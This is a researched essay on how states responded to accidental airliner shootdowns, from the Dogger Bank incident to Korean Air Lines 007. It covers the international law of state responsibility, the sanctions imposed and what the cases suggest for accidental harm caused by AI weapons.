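# State responses to accidental lethal harm: KAL 007, Iran Air 655 and MH17

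## What states can do when another state kills by mistake

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed from its route between Anchorage and Seoul, killing all 269 people aboard. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 aboard. On 17 July 2014 a Russian missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army, killing all 298 aboard. No government has admitted that it meant to kill those passengers. Such deaths are accidental lethal harm, meaning deaths of foreign civilians that the responsible government did not intend, whether the cause was mistaken identity, a malfunction or an order based on false information.

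The airliner cases are relevant to artificial intelligence because threats cannot directly deter accidents. A government deters by threatening to penalise a choice, for example by promising to fight if it is invaded. In an accident, nobody in the capital chose to kill a planeload of travellers. The same would be true of an AI accident, meaning harm from an AI system that neither its operator nor its government chose. The threat of a penalty can still influence earlier decisions that make an accident more or less likely, such as where to station a warship, whom to supply with missiles, or how long to test an automated weapon before sending it to sea. But it does so only if governments expect to be penalised, and the airliner cases show whether they were. The cases also bear on the opposite danger, that an injured state mistakes an accident for an attack and answers with force.

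### Five kinds of response

There are five kinds of response to a shootdown. Some come from the state whose forces fired, some from the states that lost citizens, and some from other governments.

| Response | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Another state imposes a cost because of the deaths: sanctions, loss of landing rights, prosecution of individuals | Condemnation alone; sanctions that were already in force for another reason |
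| Compensation | Money reaches the victims' families or their state | A promise, or an offer that nobody accepts |
| Denial | The responsible government disputes that its forces fired, or disputes the facts around the shot | A plea of honest mistake that concedes the facts |
| Escalation | A state raises the level of military force or threat, by an alert, a deployment or a strike | Angry speeches; the expulsion of diplomats |
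| Change of rules | States adopt a treaty, a standard or a working procedure meant to prevent a repeat | A proposal that no body adopts |

Punishment and escalation count as responses only if the deaths prompted them, which is hard to establish because the states involved usually had other disputes. The European Union was already sanctioning Russia over Crimea when Flight 17 was shot down, and Flight 655 was shot down while American warships were skirmishing with Iranian boats. Timing and official statements can suggest a government's motive but rarely prove it. If ministers had already prepared a sanction and imposed it after a crash, it is fair to attribute only the added speed or severity to the crash.

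Reparation is what a state owes for breaking international law, so a government that pays under that name admits the breach. An ex gratia payment can give the same people the same amount without any such admission. Both count as compensation, but a promise to pay does not, because payment can be delayed. Bulgaria announced that it would compensate the families after its fighters shot down an Israeli airliner in 1955, and *Legal Liability to Pay Compensation for the Destruction of Foreign Aircraft* (Dickens, 1989) notes the delays that followed.

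A government can deny that its forces fired at all, or it can admit the shot but deny blame, claiming that the aircraft was spying or that its crew ignored warnings. Governments also change position, sometimes within days, so the date of a statement matters as much as its content.

Dickens, a lawyer writing the year after the Iran Air shootdown, argued that by 1955 a customary rule was emerging that the responsible state owed a detailed account of what happened, an apology with assurances against a repeat, and compensation for the victims. This describes well what other governments demanded, but the evidence that it was binding law is weak. Dickens took the formula from Bulgaria's own diplomatic note, and Bulgaria was seeking admission to the United Nations at the time.

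### What "accident" can mean

Killing "by mistake" can refer to three kinds of event. In a case of mistaken identity, the weapon works as its operator intends, but the operator is wrong about the target. In a malfunction, the weapon or its sensors do something that nobody ordered. According to investigators in Moscow, Siberia Airlines Flight 1812 was lost this way over the Black Sea in October 2001, with 78 people aboard, when a missile that Ukrainian forces had launched at a target drone during an exercise hit the airliner. In an unauthorised act, a subordinate fires on purpose but without orders, or against them. A single event can fit more than one description. Iran said that Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 was lost in January 2020 because an air-defence operator mistook it for a hostile target and fired without clearance.

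If the three core cases were accidents, the mistake was about the identity of the aircraft, since someone meant to fire each time. The Soviet pilot had an order to destroy the intruder, the captain of the *Vincennes* authorised the launch, and a Buk, the type of missile system that brought down Flight 17, needs a crew to pick a target and launch at it. The dispute is over what those people believed they were firing at. The Soviet government spoke of an American spy plane and the US Navy of an attacking Iranian fighter. The most likely account of Flight 17 is that the crew thought it was a Ukrainian military aircraft. Iran called the 1988 attack deliberate, American officials in 1983 accused Moscow of knowingly killing civilians, and Russia denies any part in the 2014 launch. It is much harder to establish what a crew believed than where a missile was launched, and the government best placed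 to know what the crew believed also has the strongest reason to slant its account.

An AI weapon that selects its own targets could misclassify an airliner much as a tired radar crew might, but no human would mean to fire at the moment of launch. The airliner cases are therefore direct evidence of how states treat a person's honest mistake, but only indirect evidence of how they would treat a machine's error.

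### When a state is responsible in law

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on what follows when one state wrongs another in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The 59 articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as a statement of customary law, the rules that bind states because states follow them as law. In October and November 2025 the UN General Assembly's legal committee again discussed whether to turn the articles into a convention (United Nations, *Sixth Committee (Legal)*), and governments remain divided. Speaking for the United States, Thornton (2025), in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, said that the articles had given states "useful guidance" and that views on the next step still differed. The United Kingdom, in a speech to the same meeting,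 *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), praised them as one of the Commission's most important achievements.

Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation that binds it.

Attribution involves two questions that people often confuse in public debate. Factual attribution means establishing who fired, from where and under whose command, which investigators do using evidence such as radar tapes and missile fragments. Legal attribution means deciding whether that person's act counts in law as the act of a state. This is easy for regular forces. Under Article 4 the conduct of any state organ is the state's own, whatever the organ's position, and under Article 7 this remains true when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. Legal attribution is harder for militias. Article 8 covers people who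 act on a state's instructions or under its "direction or control" in carrying out the conduct. In a 1986 judgment on American support for the Nicaraguan Contras, the International Court of Justice held that money, weapons and training were not enough without control of the particular operations. Of the three core cases, only Flight 17 raises this problem, because separatists held the ground from which the missile came.

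The second condition, breach, depends on which obligation applies. Obligations that a shootdown may breach include the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, the human right to life and the treaties on civil aviation. Under Article 13, the obligation must bind the state at the time of the act. Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which prohibits using weapons against civil aircraft, was drafted after 1983 and came into force only in 1998. As a treaty rule, it therefore covers Flight 17 but not the two earlier cases.

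Neither condition for state responsibility mentions intent, so a state can commit a wrongful act even if no official meant any harm. Intent matters only where the particular rule requires it, as the ban on genocide does. But not every mistake is a breach. Some rules require reasonable care rather than a perfect result, and the United States argued after the Iran Air shootdown that an honest mistake of fact could leave an act of self-defence lawful. That argument is about what the rule on force requires. The International Law Commission left such questions to the individual rules and dealt only with the consequences of breaking them.

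Those consequences begin with full reparation, for moral as well as material damage (Article 31). Restitution, which means restoring the earlier situation, is impossible for the dead. That leaves compensation for any loss that has a financial measure, with interest where full reparation requires it, and satisfaction, which may be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. Satisfaction may not humiliate the state that gives it. Article 39 reduces what a state owes where the victim or the injured state contributed to the harm by a wilful or negligent act. Governments that shoot down airliners often argue that the crew was off course or ignored the radio. Under Article 39, that argument can reduce the reparation owed, but it does not remove responsibility.

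If the responsible state refuses, the injured state may take countermeasures, which means suspending an obligation it owes to the wrongdoer, such as its duty under an air services treaty to let the other state's airline land. Under Article 49 the only permissible aim is to induce the wrongdoer to meet its obligations, so a minister who announces such a step as a punishment weakens the legal case for it. Countermeasures may not involve force or override fundamental human rights, and they must be commensurate with the injury. Before taking them, the injured state must normally call for compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate. It must suspend them once the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, unless the wrongdoer is obstructing the case in bad faith. Because a shootdown is over in minutes, an injured state that goes to court generally has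 to give up its countermeasures while it waits for judgment, which can take years.

None of these limits applies to unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as expelling diplomats, cancelling a visit or refusing trade that no treaty guarantees. Lawyers call this retorsion. Any government can use it, including one that lost no citizens, without a finding that the shootdown was unlawful. Much of what states do to punish one another after an airliner is shot down is retorsion.

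The responsible state may also plead force majeure. Article 23 excuses an act due to an irresistible force or an unforeseen event that is beyond the state's control and makes compliance "materially impossible". Misreading a display does not meet this test, because the crew could have held its fire. A malfunction, such as lightning setting off a missile on its launcher, comes closer. Even then, the plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation, "either alone or in combination with other factors", or if the state had assumed the risk. Poor maintenance would defeat the plea, and a live-fire exercise beside a busy air route probably would too. A government that fields a weapon able to fire without a human decision would have trouble arguing that a wrong decision by that weapon was unforeseen. Even if the plea succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether the state must compensate for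 material loss.

### What the international bodies can do

The articles have no dedicated court or police force, so an injured state that wants to do more than take countermeasures itself has to go to an international body. Three such bodies have mattered in the airliner cases.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, can move quickly. Its Council, which the member states elect, can send a fact-finding team, condemn a shootdown and start work on new safety standards or treaty amendments. It can also decide disputes between states under the Chicago Convention, as Australia and the Netherlands asked it to do over Flight 17. It cannot order economic sanctions. Nor can it force a government to hand over radar recordings or let investigators interview a missile crew, so its fact-finding depends on cooperation from the state under suspicion.

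The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, can declare a breach and order reparation in a binding judgment, but only if both states have consented. States can consent through a special agreement for one case, a clause in a treaty that both have joined, or a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in general. In 1959 the Court dismissed Israel's case over an airliner that Bulgaria had shot down in 1955, because Bulgaria had not validly consented. Consent was also an obstacle in the three core cases. The Soviet Union never made a standing declaration, Russia has not made one, and the United States had withdrawn its own by 1986. Without a special agreement, a state suing any of these governments needed a treaty clause that covered the dispute.

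On paper, the UN Security Council has the most power. It can order sanctions that bind every member state, authorise force and create criminal tribunals, and a state that wins in the ICJ can ask it to enforce the judgment. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). The government accused in each core case had a veto. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution on the Korean airliner in September 1983, and Russia vetoed a proposed tribunal for Flight 17 in July 2015. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or tribunals.

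Prosecutors can charge individual soldiers or commanders in national courts under domestic law, without a UN vote. Several states allow trial in the defendant's absence, but a convicted defendant will not go to prison while their own government refuses to extradite them. Families who want to sue the foreign state itself usually face the obstacle of sovereign immunity, the rule that shields one state from the courts of another.

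## Mistaken attacks before 1983: inquiry, apology and payment

Governments had a customary way of settling fatal accidents long before 1983. The responsible state apologised in public, denied that it had meant to provoke anyone and offered money for the dead and the damage. The political scientist Lebow (1978) described this formula in *Accidentes y crisis* and explained why both sides could accept it. An apology conceded that the responsible state had no right to act as it did, which protected the injured state's reputation. The responsible state lost little face because it was backing down from a challenge it had never meant to make. Lebow knew of only one true accident in the twentieth century that had brought two countries to the brink of war, and only two people died in it.

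### The Dogger Bank, 1904

In October 1904 Russia, which was losing a war with Japan, sent its Baltic Fleet to the Far East to reverse its losses. The commander, Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky, expected Japanese torpedo boats to ambush him in European waters. Some warnings of an ambush came from agents whom a Russian captain had recruited in Copenhagen. In Lebow's account, these agents reported suspicious vessels to justify their cost. On the evening of 21 October a Russian transport that had fallen behind with engine trouble fired on a Swedish ship and other passing vessels, then radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it from all sides.

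At about one in the morning the Russian flagship came upon some thirty trawlers from the English port of Hull, fishing at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. Lookouts saw a green rocket, the fishing fleet's signal to trawl to starboard, and then an unlit shape they took for a torpedo boat. The Russians fired for ten to twelve minutes. They killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank one trawler, damaged five more and hit their own cruiser *Aurora*. Then they sailed on without offering help. Another Russian division had met the same trawlers a little earlier, turned a searchlight on them, seen that they were harmless and moved on.

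The first official accounts contradicted each other. On 25 October, according to Smith's *Anglo-Russian Relations and the Dogger Bank Incident* (1955), the Tsar sent Britain his sincere regret and promised satisfaction to the victims once the facts were clear. Two days later the Foreign Office received a report from Rozhestvensky, who blamed two torpedo boats that had approached without lights and excused the failure to help the trawlers by citing their "apparent complicity". The British foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, replied that nobody in Britain would believe the report.

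Britain demanded that Russia hold back the officers responsible before the fleet left the Spanish port of Vigo, accept an independent international inquiry, and punish anyone the inquiry found guilty. The Russian foreign minister called the demand for trial and punishment humiliating. The Spectator (1904) suggested that the British might have accepted a Russian court martial if Russia had stopped the fleet and convened one at once, but that they could not trust a purely Russian inquiry after Russia had seemed anxious to defend its ships.

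War was a real possibility for about three days. On 26 October Lansdowne warned the Russian ambassador that if the fleet sailed past Vigo, "we might find ourselves at war before the week was over". The next day the Admiralty told its commander at Gibraltar that he might have to stop the Russians "by persuasion if possible, but by force if necessary". This order became public when Britain published its diplomatic papers, the Auckland *Sun* reported in *War Was Very Near* (1929). Russia made this unnecessary on 28 October, when it told the fleet to wait at Vigo and proposed an international commission of inquiry. The idea came from France, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*. King Edward VII had wanted the officers punished, but that day he advised Lansdowne not to press for it, because Russia could not accept the humiliation.

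Two deaths would hardly have caused such a crisis between friendly states, but Britain was Japan's ally, and that summer Russian warships had seized one British merchant ship and sunk another. Russia had good reason to give way, since the British force was much stronger and Russia was already at war with Japan.

The commission was a new device. The Hague Convention of 1899 had provided for international inquiries that would report on disputed facts and leave governments free to decide what to do about them. Under the UK Treaty Series' *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904), Britain, Russia, France and the United States each appointed a senior naval officer, and those four chose a fifth, an Austrian admiral. Britain and Russia each also had a legal adviser and an agent to present its case. The commissioners decided by majority vote. The two governments shared the costs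 and promised to supply information "to the utmost extent which they may find possible", which left each to judge what was possible.

Britain insisted that the commission also say who was responsible and how much blame they bore, although the Hague rules confined such reports to the facts. Smith describes how Russia tried to strike out first "responsibility" and then "blame". Russia gave way when the text was extended to cover the subjects of other countries, so the article no longer seemed aimed only at Russian officers.

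The commissioners heard trawlermen and Russian sailors in Paris from 19 January 1905 and reported in late February (Choate (1905), *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*). The majority found that no torpedo boats had been nearby, that Rozhestvensky was responsible, and that opening fire "was not justifiable". They also thought that the firing to starboard had gone on too long. The Russian commissioner dissented, maintaining that hostile vessels had provoked the attack. But the majority considered Rozhestvensky's standing orders reasonable in wartime, and all the commissioners agreed that he had tried to protect any trawler he recognised. The report ended by stating that nothing in it discredited his military qualities or his humanity.

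This mixture allowed both governments to accept the result. Russia had promised to compensate the fishermen whatever the commission found, and on 9 March 1905 it paid £65,000 to settle all claims. Rozhestvensky kept his command. Smith even calls the incident a catalyst for the 1907 agreement between Britain and Russia over their rival interests in Asia.

### China and Bulgaria, 1954 and 1955

Attacks on airliners raised a new difficulty, because the state that fired could say it was defending its own airspace. In April 1952 Soviet fighters shot at an Air France airliner flying to Berlin and injured several people. As Dickens recounts, the three Western powers in Germany called firing on an unarmed aircraft in peacetime "entirely inadmissible", wherever the aircraft was. The Soviet government answered that the crew had ignored orders to land and that its pilots had fired only warning shots.

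On 23 July 1954 Chinese fighters shot down a Cathay Pacific airliner flying from Bangkok to Hong Kong off the island of Hainan, killing ten people. The captain said the fighters had attacked without warning and aimed at the fuel tanks. Within days China accepted responsibility. In a note, it explained that the pilots had mistaken the airliner for a Chinese Nationalist military aircraft on its way to raid a base at Yulin, called the event "entirely accidental", apologised and agreed to pay compensation. This response is the closest match to Lebow's formula among the airliner cases. It did not prevent further violence on 26 July, when American carrier aircraft searching for survivors shot down two Chinese fighters that, according to the United States, had attacked first.

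On 27 July 1955 Bulgarian fighters shot down El Al Flight 402, which had strayed over Bulgaria on its way from Vienna to Israel, killing all 58 people aboard. The next day the government expressed deep regret, said that its anti-aircraft defences had been unable to identify the aircraft, and offered to pay its share of the material damage. In August, after an American protest, it changed its account, saying that fighters had intercepted the airliner and opened fire when the crew ignored a warning to land. But it admitted that its forces had shown "a certain haste", and it promised to punish the culprits and compensate the families.

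Bulgaria was much less forthcoming with evidence. It allowed three Israeli investigators about seven hours at the wreck and no interviews with witnesses, and later withheld logs and instruments from the aircraft. In September its envoy told Israel that he hoped the incident would not affect Israel's support for Bulgarian membership of the United Nations. Bulgaria joined that December. In August 1957, in reply to an American claim for $257,875, it disclaimed legal liability and offered the families an ex gratia payment of 56,000 leva, without giving a reason. The United States argued that the original admission had been a ploy to win UN membership, and Dickens finds the argument convincing. The sequence of events is consistent with that argument but does not establish what Bulgarian officials intended in 1955.

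Israel, the United States and Britain all sued Bulgaria at the International Court of Justice. Papp (2016), in *States' interpretation of the rules of international law*, finds that their written arguments all relied on the Court's 1949 judgment against Albania over mines in the Corfu Channel, which rested on "elementary considerations of humanity". Britain held that only self-defence could justify force against a foreign aircraft. The United States, however, said that in an extreme case a state might have no alternative to destroying an aircraft, such as an unannounced military aircraft heading at speed for a high-security area. Israel argued that Bulgaria had used violence out of all proportion to any threat.

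The Court never considered these arguments. Bulgaria had accepted the jurisdiction of the Court's predecessor in 1921, and the new Court's statute carried such acceptances over. In May 1959 the judges held that this rule covered only founding members of the United Nations, and Bulgaria was not one. Israel's case failed, and the United States and Britain dropped theirs. In June 1963, nearly eight years after the shootdown, Bulgaria paid Israel up to the maximum that the Warsaw Convention allowed for airline accidents.

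### Libyan Arab Airlines 114, 1973

On 21 February 1973, eighteen years after the attack on El Al 402, Israeli jets shot down a Libyan airliner flying from Tripoli to Cairo. The airliner had lost its way and crossed the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967. The jets signalled to it to land and fired warning shots, then shot it down as it turned back towards Egypt. Of the 113 people aboard, 108 died.

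Israel admitted the shooting at once and said that its pilots had meant to force the aircraft to land, although they suspected a spying mission. The surviving co-pilot said that the French captain had understood the Israeli pilots' signals but tried to get away because Israel and Libya were enemies. On Egyptian tapes of the cockpit's radio traffic, however, the captain told Cairo that he was lost and that Egyptian fighters were following him. If he believed the fighters were Egyptian, he had no reason to think the signals came from an enemy.

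The next day the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, conceded that there was no evidence of a threat to Israel's security, but he defended the pilots and opposed compensation because paying would imply guilt. The cabinet overruled him within three days. It announced a voluntary payment "in deference to humanitarian considerations", and on 6 March set the amount at $30,000 for each person killed and between $10,000 and $30,000 for each of the injured. Lebow treats this as a case where the formula does not hold. Israel wanted to keep its right to deal with intruders, so it paid but did not apologise, since an apology would have put that right in doubt.

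The ICAO Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, condemned Israel and ordered an investigation by 105 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions. The United States tried and failed to replace "condemning" with "deploring", then voted for the resolution while stating that it did not prejudge the facts. After the investigation, the ICAO Council found no justification for the attack and called Israel's attitude "a flagrant violation" of the Chicago Convention's principles. Arab governments called the attack a crime and a massacre, but no international body penalised Israel.

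### Korean Air Lines 902, 1978

On 20 April 1978 a Korean Air Lines Boeing 707 flying from Paris to Seoul via Alaska turned far off course and entered Soviet airspace near Murmansk. A Soviet fighter hit its left wing with a missile. The captain landed the airliner on a frozen lake, and 107 of the 109 people aboard survived.

According to Soviet reports, the crew had ignored orders to land, and the Soviet news agency announced that the captain and navigator had confessed. The confessions deserve little weight because both men were in Soviet custody. The captain later said he had slowed down and switched on his navigation lights to show that he would follow the fighter. The Soviet authorities kept the flight recorders and refused to work with foreign investigators, so nobody outside the Soviet Union could check either version.

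Neither South Korea nor any other government protested. South Korea thanked Moscow for returning the passengers, asked for the two airmen, and thanked Moscow again when they came home in the following days. The Soviet Union paid no compensation and sent South Korea a $100,000 bill for looking after the passengers, which Seoul never paid.

Dickens reads too much into this silence in suggesting that it may mean states accepted force against an airliner that disobeyed clear instructions. Seoul had no diplomatic relations with Moscow and wanted its citizens back, which was reason enough to say nothing, and the low death toll gave other governments little cause to speak first. But the Soviet air defence command had fired on a civilian airliner and faced no consequences for it, five years before a second Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace.

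### Money without a judgment

| Case | Deaths | First official account | Admission | Payment | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank, 1904 | 2 | Regret from the Tsar; an attack by torpedo boats, according to the admiral | Regret after four days; Russia accepted the commission's report after four months | £65,000 in 1905 | None, though Britain threatened force |
| Cathay Pacific, 1954 | 10 | Pilots mistook it for a Nationalist military aircraft | Within days | China agreed to pay | None |
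| El Al 402, 1955 | 58 | Gunners could not identify it | Next day; Bulgaria disclaimed liability in 1957 | Ex gratia offer in 1957; payment to Israel in 1963 | None |
| Libyan Arab Airlines 114, 1973 | 108 | Pilots meant to force it to land | Admitted the shooting at once, but not liability | $30,000 for each death | None; ICAO condemned Israel |
| Korean Air Lines 902, 1978 | 2 | Crew ignored orders to land | None | None | None |

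The response was not proportional to the number of deaths. Two deaths brought Britain and Russia close to war in 1904, while 108 deaths in 1973 led to a condemnation. Relations between the governments mattered more, as did what the responsible state had to lose by apologising. Russia on the high seas and China off Hainan claimed no right to attack what they had hit, so they lost little by saying they had made a mistake. Bulgaria and Israel were asserting control of airspace, and both eventually offered money while refusing to admit liability. The United States did the same when it settled with Iran in 1996 over Flight 655.

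No court ruled on whether any of these attacks was lawful. The Dogger Bank commission was not a court, and the only case to reach one, over El Al 402, was dismissed for lack of jurisdiction. Papp notes that by 2016 the International Court of Justice had never decided the merits of a dispute over an attack on an aircraft. The ICAO Council first decided the merits of such a dispute in the Flight 17 case. A government that shot down an airliner in 1983 could therefore expect demands for an explanation, an apology and money, but it had little reason to fear a judgment or sanctions.

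## Korean Air Lines 007, 1983: denial, limited sanctions and a new rule

Flight 007 left Anchorage for Seoul on 31 August 1983, and its crew made their fatal error within minutes of take-off. Pilots of a Boeing 747 could set the autopilot to hold a compass heading or to follow a route stored in the inertial navigation system, which calculates an aircraft's position from its movements. On Flight 007 the autopilot held one heading for more than five hours. The crew either never switched it to the inertial system or switched it when the aircraft was already more than 7.5 nautical miles off its track, too far for the system to take over. ICAO reached this conclusion in 1993, after its investigators obtained the flight recorders, and they found no sign that the crew knew the aircraft was off course.

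At Bethel, the last beacon in Alaska, the airliner was 12 nautical miles off its track. Near Kamchatka, where the Soviet Union based nuclear submarines, it was about 160 miles off. An American RC-135 reconnaissance jet was circling north-east of the peninsula to watch for a Soviet missile test. According to ICAO, the Soviet air defence command assumed that the unknown aircraft on its radar was also an RC-135, because it was behaving much as earlier intruders had. Fighters from Kamchatka failed to catch the airliner and had to return to base, and it flew on across the Sea of Okhotsk towards the island of Sakhalin.

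### What the Soviet officers knew

At 5:53 a.m. local time, before any pilot had seen the aircraft, commanders on Sakhalin ordered ground controllers to treat it as a combat target and destroy it if it violated the border. At 6:08 Gennady Osipovich, flying a Su-15 fighter, reported an aircraft four or five kilometres away, but it was too dark for him to tell the type. Someone suggested that four vapour trails would mean an RC-135, though a Boeing 747 also has four engines.

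At 6:17 an officer remarked that the intruder might be a passenger aircraft. Confusion followed over whether its lights were on, and someone confirmed the order to destroy it, saying, "If there are no lights it cannot be a passenger". But at 6:18 Osipovich, answering his controllers' questions, reported that the navigation lights and flashing beacon were on. The command repeated the order at 6:22. ICAO found that by then the commanders were most concerned about time, because the aircraft was about to leave Soviet airspace.

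Osipovich had tried to warn the crew by flashing his lights and, at 6:21, firing a burst from his cannon. The cockpit recording shows that the crew noticed neither. No Soviet unit called them on 121.5 MHz, the international distress frequency. Then the airliner climbed from 33,000 to 35,000 feet, a routine change of level that the Soviet command took for evasion. Osipovich fired two missiles, and at least one hit at 6:26. ICAO could not establish whether the airliner was inside Soviet airspace at that moment.

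In a 1996 newspaper interview, Osipovich said he had seen two rows of windows and known that the aircraft was a civilian type, but had thought the military might be using it. He said he had not told his controllers because they had not asked. If he remembered correctly, he knew more about the aircraft than the officers who ordered him to fire. However, a recollection from thirteen years later is weak evidence, and ICAO could not test it because its team was unable to meet him in 1993.

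ICAO investigated the shootdown twice and reached similar conclusions about how the aircraft was misidentified. The 1983 investigation, which had neither the flight recorders nor the Soviet tapes, concluded that the Soviet authorities had assumed they were tracking an intelligence aircraft and so had made no exhaustive effort to identify it by sight. Ten years later, with recordings from the Soviet command centres, ICAO found that the command had assumed the aircraft was an RC-135 before ordering its destruction, though some doubt apparently remained. It also found that the Soviet fighters had not followed its standards for intercepting civil aircraft. The shootdown was therefore a case of mistaken identity, but a reckless one, because at least one officer had questioned what the aircraft was and nobody waited for a reliable answer.

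The American government at first rejected the Soviet claim of mistaken identity, and Aviation Week (1983) reported on 12 September that officials had "hard evidence" against it. Three years later the CIA (1986) told Senator Jesse Helms that Soviet personnel had consciously chosen to fire, but that the immediate cause of the shootdown was their failure to identify the airliner early, when they still had time to force it down by other means.

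The Soviet officers also had a reason to hurry. In April 1983 American naval aircraft had flown over Soviet bases in the Kuril Islands, and the Soviet military had dismissed or reprimanded officers who failed to stop them. An officer on Sakhalin risked discipline if an intruder escaped, whereas no foreign government had penalized the Soviet Union for attacking the Korean airliner in 1978.

### From an unknown aircraft to a spy plane

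The Soviet government took six days to admit that its forces had fired. *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (Martynov, 1992), by a Russian Foreign Ministry official, uses Soviet files to trace the changes in the government's account, quoting both the public statements and the secret instructions to embassies.

On 1 September, after American officials asked whether the airliner might have landed on Sakhalin, Moscow replied that an aircraft of unknown nationality had twice entered Soviet airspace, ignored Soviet fighters and flown on towards the Sea of Japan. It told Washington and Tokyo that searchers had found signs of a possible crash near the island of Moneron. The version that the news agency TASS published for Soviet readers did not mention those signs.

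In a longer statement published on 3 September, TASS added that Soviet fighters had fired warning shots with tracer rounds. It claimed that the intruder had then left Soviet airspace and that radar had lost it about ten minutes later. TASS expressed regret for the deaths but blamed American intelligence for planning the flight. When other governments asked for a more official response, Moscow told its ambassadors that this statement was the government's position.

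On 6 September the American delegation played the Security Council a recording of the Soviet pilots, which American and Japanese listening posts had intercepted. The Soviet government had already told its mission not to discuss whether any such recording was authentic. The same day it admitted that a fighter had carried out an order to "halt the flight". It offered condolences but insisted that the pilots could not have known the aircraft was civilian, and it placed the entire responsibility on American leaders. The next day the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told a conference in Madrid that Soviet borders were sacred. On 9 September the chief of the general staff, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, told a press conference that investigators had "irrefutably proven" a planned intelligence operation.

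On 12 September, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, Oleg Troyanovsky, claimed in the Security Council that Soviet forces had called the airliner on the distress frequency and that it had flown without navigation lights (*2476th Meeting*, 1983). The Soviet military's tapes, which nobody outside the Soviet Union could hear until 1993, contradicted both claims. Troyanovsky also said, correctly, that Osipovich had fired his cannon, which American officials had denied until the previous day.

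Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, pointed out that the Soviet Union was contradicting itself by claiming both that the airliner was a spy plane and that Soviet pilots had mistaken it for a spy plane, the RC-135. She also recalled that when a Soviet submarine ran aground near a Swedish naval base in 1981, Moscow blamed faulty instruments and expected Sweden to accept that explanation. The British ambassador argued that the attack was unlawful even under the Soviet Union's own border law, which allowed force to stop a violation or detain the violator, because the airliner was about to leave Soviet airspace and missiles could not detain it.

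Kirkpatrick argued that Moscow could have contained the damage by admitting a terrible mistake, offering compensation and joining a review. The settlements after earlier attacks make this plausible, and China had escaped any penalty in 1954 by doing much of this. But the Soviet Union, like Israel in 1973, was unwilling to cast doubt on its right to use force against intruders. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, seems to have known that his forces had blundered. Anatoly Dobrynin, then Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote in his memoirs that Andropov privately blamed foolish generals and expected the affair to do lasting damage. In public, late that September, Andropov called the incident a "sophisticated provocation" by American special services.

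### The hidden flight recorders

Soviet divers recovered the cockpit voice recorder and the flight data recorder from the sea floor within about two months, according to a summary of ICAO's findings in the BAAA air accident archive. The Soviet Union did not disclose this, and on 30 November it sent Washington a nine-page list of questions about the flight and complained that a lack of information was delaying its own inquiry. In December the defence minister and the head of the KGB advised Andropov to keep the recorders secret, because each side could use the data to support its own account of the flight.

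ICAO's Secretary General visited the Soviet Union that November, and Soviet officials briefed him on their investigation but did not give him the flight recorders. His report therefore offered several hypotheses about why the aircraft had strayed. This helped Moscow in the ICAO Council, where delegates from Nigeria, Kenya and Argentina joined Soviet-bloc delegates in calling the report's conclusions unproven. In March 1984, Council President Assad Kotaite told the Soviet delegation that it had persuaded a considerable number of developing countries that the claim that the aircraft was spying had some foundation.

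The secret lasted until several months after the Soviet Union dissolved. In October 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin gave American and South Korean delegations transcripts from the cockpit recorder and called the shootdown "a Cold War catastrophe", according to The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Hands KAL Data to South Korea, U. S*. South Korean officials complained that they had received only a transcript of the last minutes and no recorder, according to The Moscow Times' *Koreans, Japanese Want More From KAL Data*. In January 1993, Russia gave the tapes to ICAO, whose investigators checked them against other data and found no sign of tampering.

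Britain's mission to ICAO described the closing session of 14 June 1993 in a telegram (UKREP ICAO, *Fact Finding Investigation Into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing 747*, 1993). Russia and South Korea accepted the factual part of the report but still disputed its conclusions, for different reasons. The Council avoided the dispute by publishing the report without endorsing it.

### What other states imposed

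Most of the penalties fell on Aeroflot, the Soviet state airline. The table draws on Martynov, *Documents Concerning the Korean Air Lines Incident*, and a list that White House staff compiled at the time.

| Measure | Imposed by | Dates and length |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Aeroflot flights or landing rights | Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Iceland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Switzerland, West Germany | Two weeks, in most cases from 15 September 1983 |
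| Ban on all flights to and from the Soviet Union | Japan | 15 to 28 September |
| Suspension of landing rights | Portugal | 30 days |
| Suspension of landing rights | Canada | 60 days, announced on 5 September |
| Suspension of airlines' dealings with Aeroflot | Australia, New Zealand | Up to 60 days |
| Ban on ticket sales; closure of Aeroflot's two offices | United States | From 12 and 15 September, until air links resumed in 1986 |
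| Boycott of flights to Moscow | Pilots' associations in twelve countries | 12 September to 3 October; planned for 60 days |

The United States had few sanctions left to impose. It had already barred Aeroflot's scheduled flights in December 1981 because of martial law in Poland, according to the White House list in the Reagan Library's *KAL 007 Shootdown* (1983). Of the measures against Aeroflot, only the ticket ban and the closures were responses to the shootdown. Washington also refused to renew an agreement on transport cooperation and suspended talks on new consulates and cultural exchanges.

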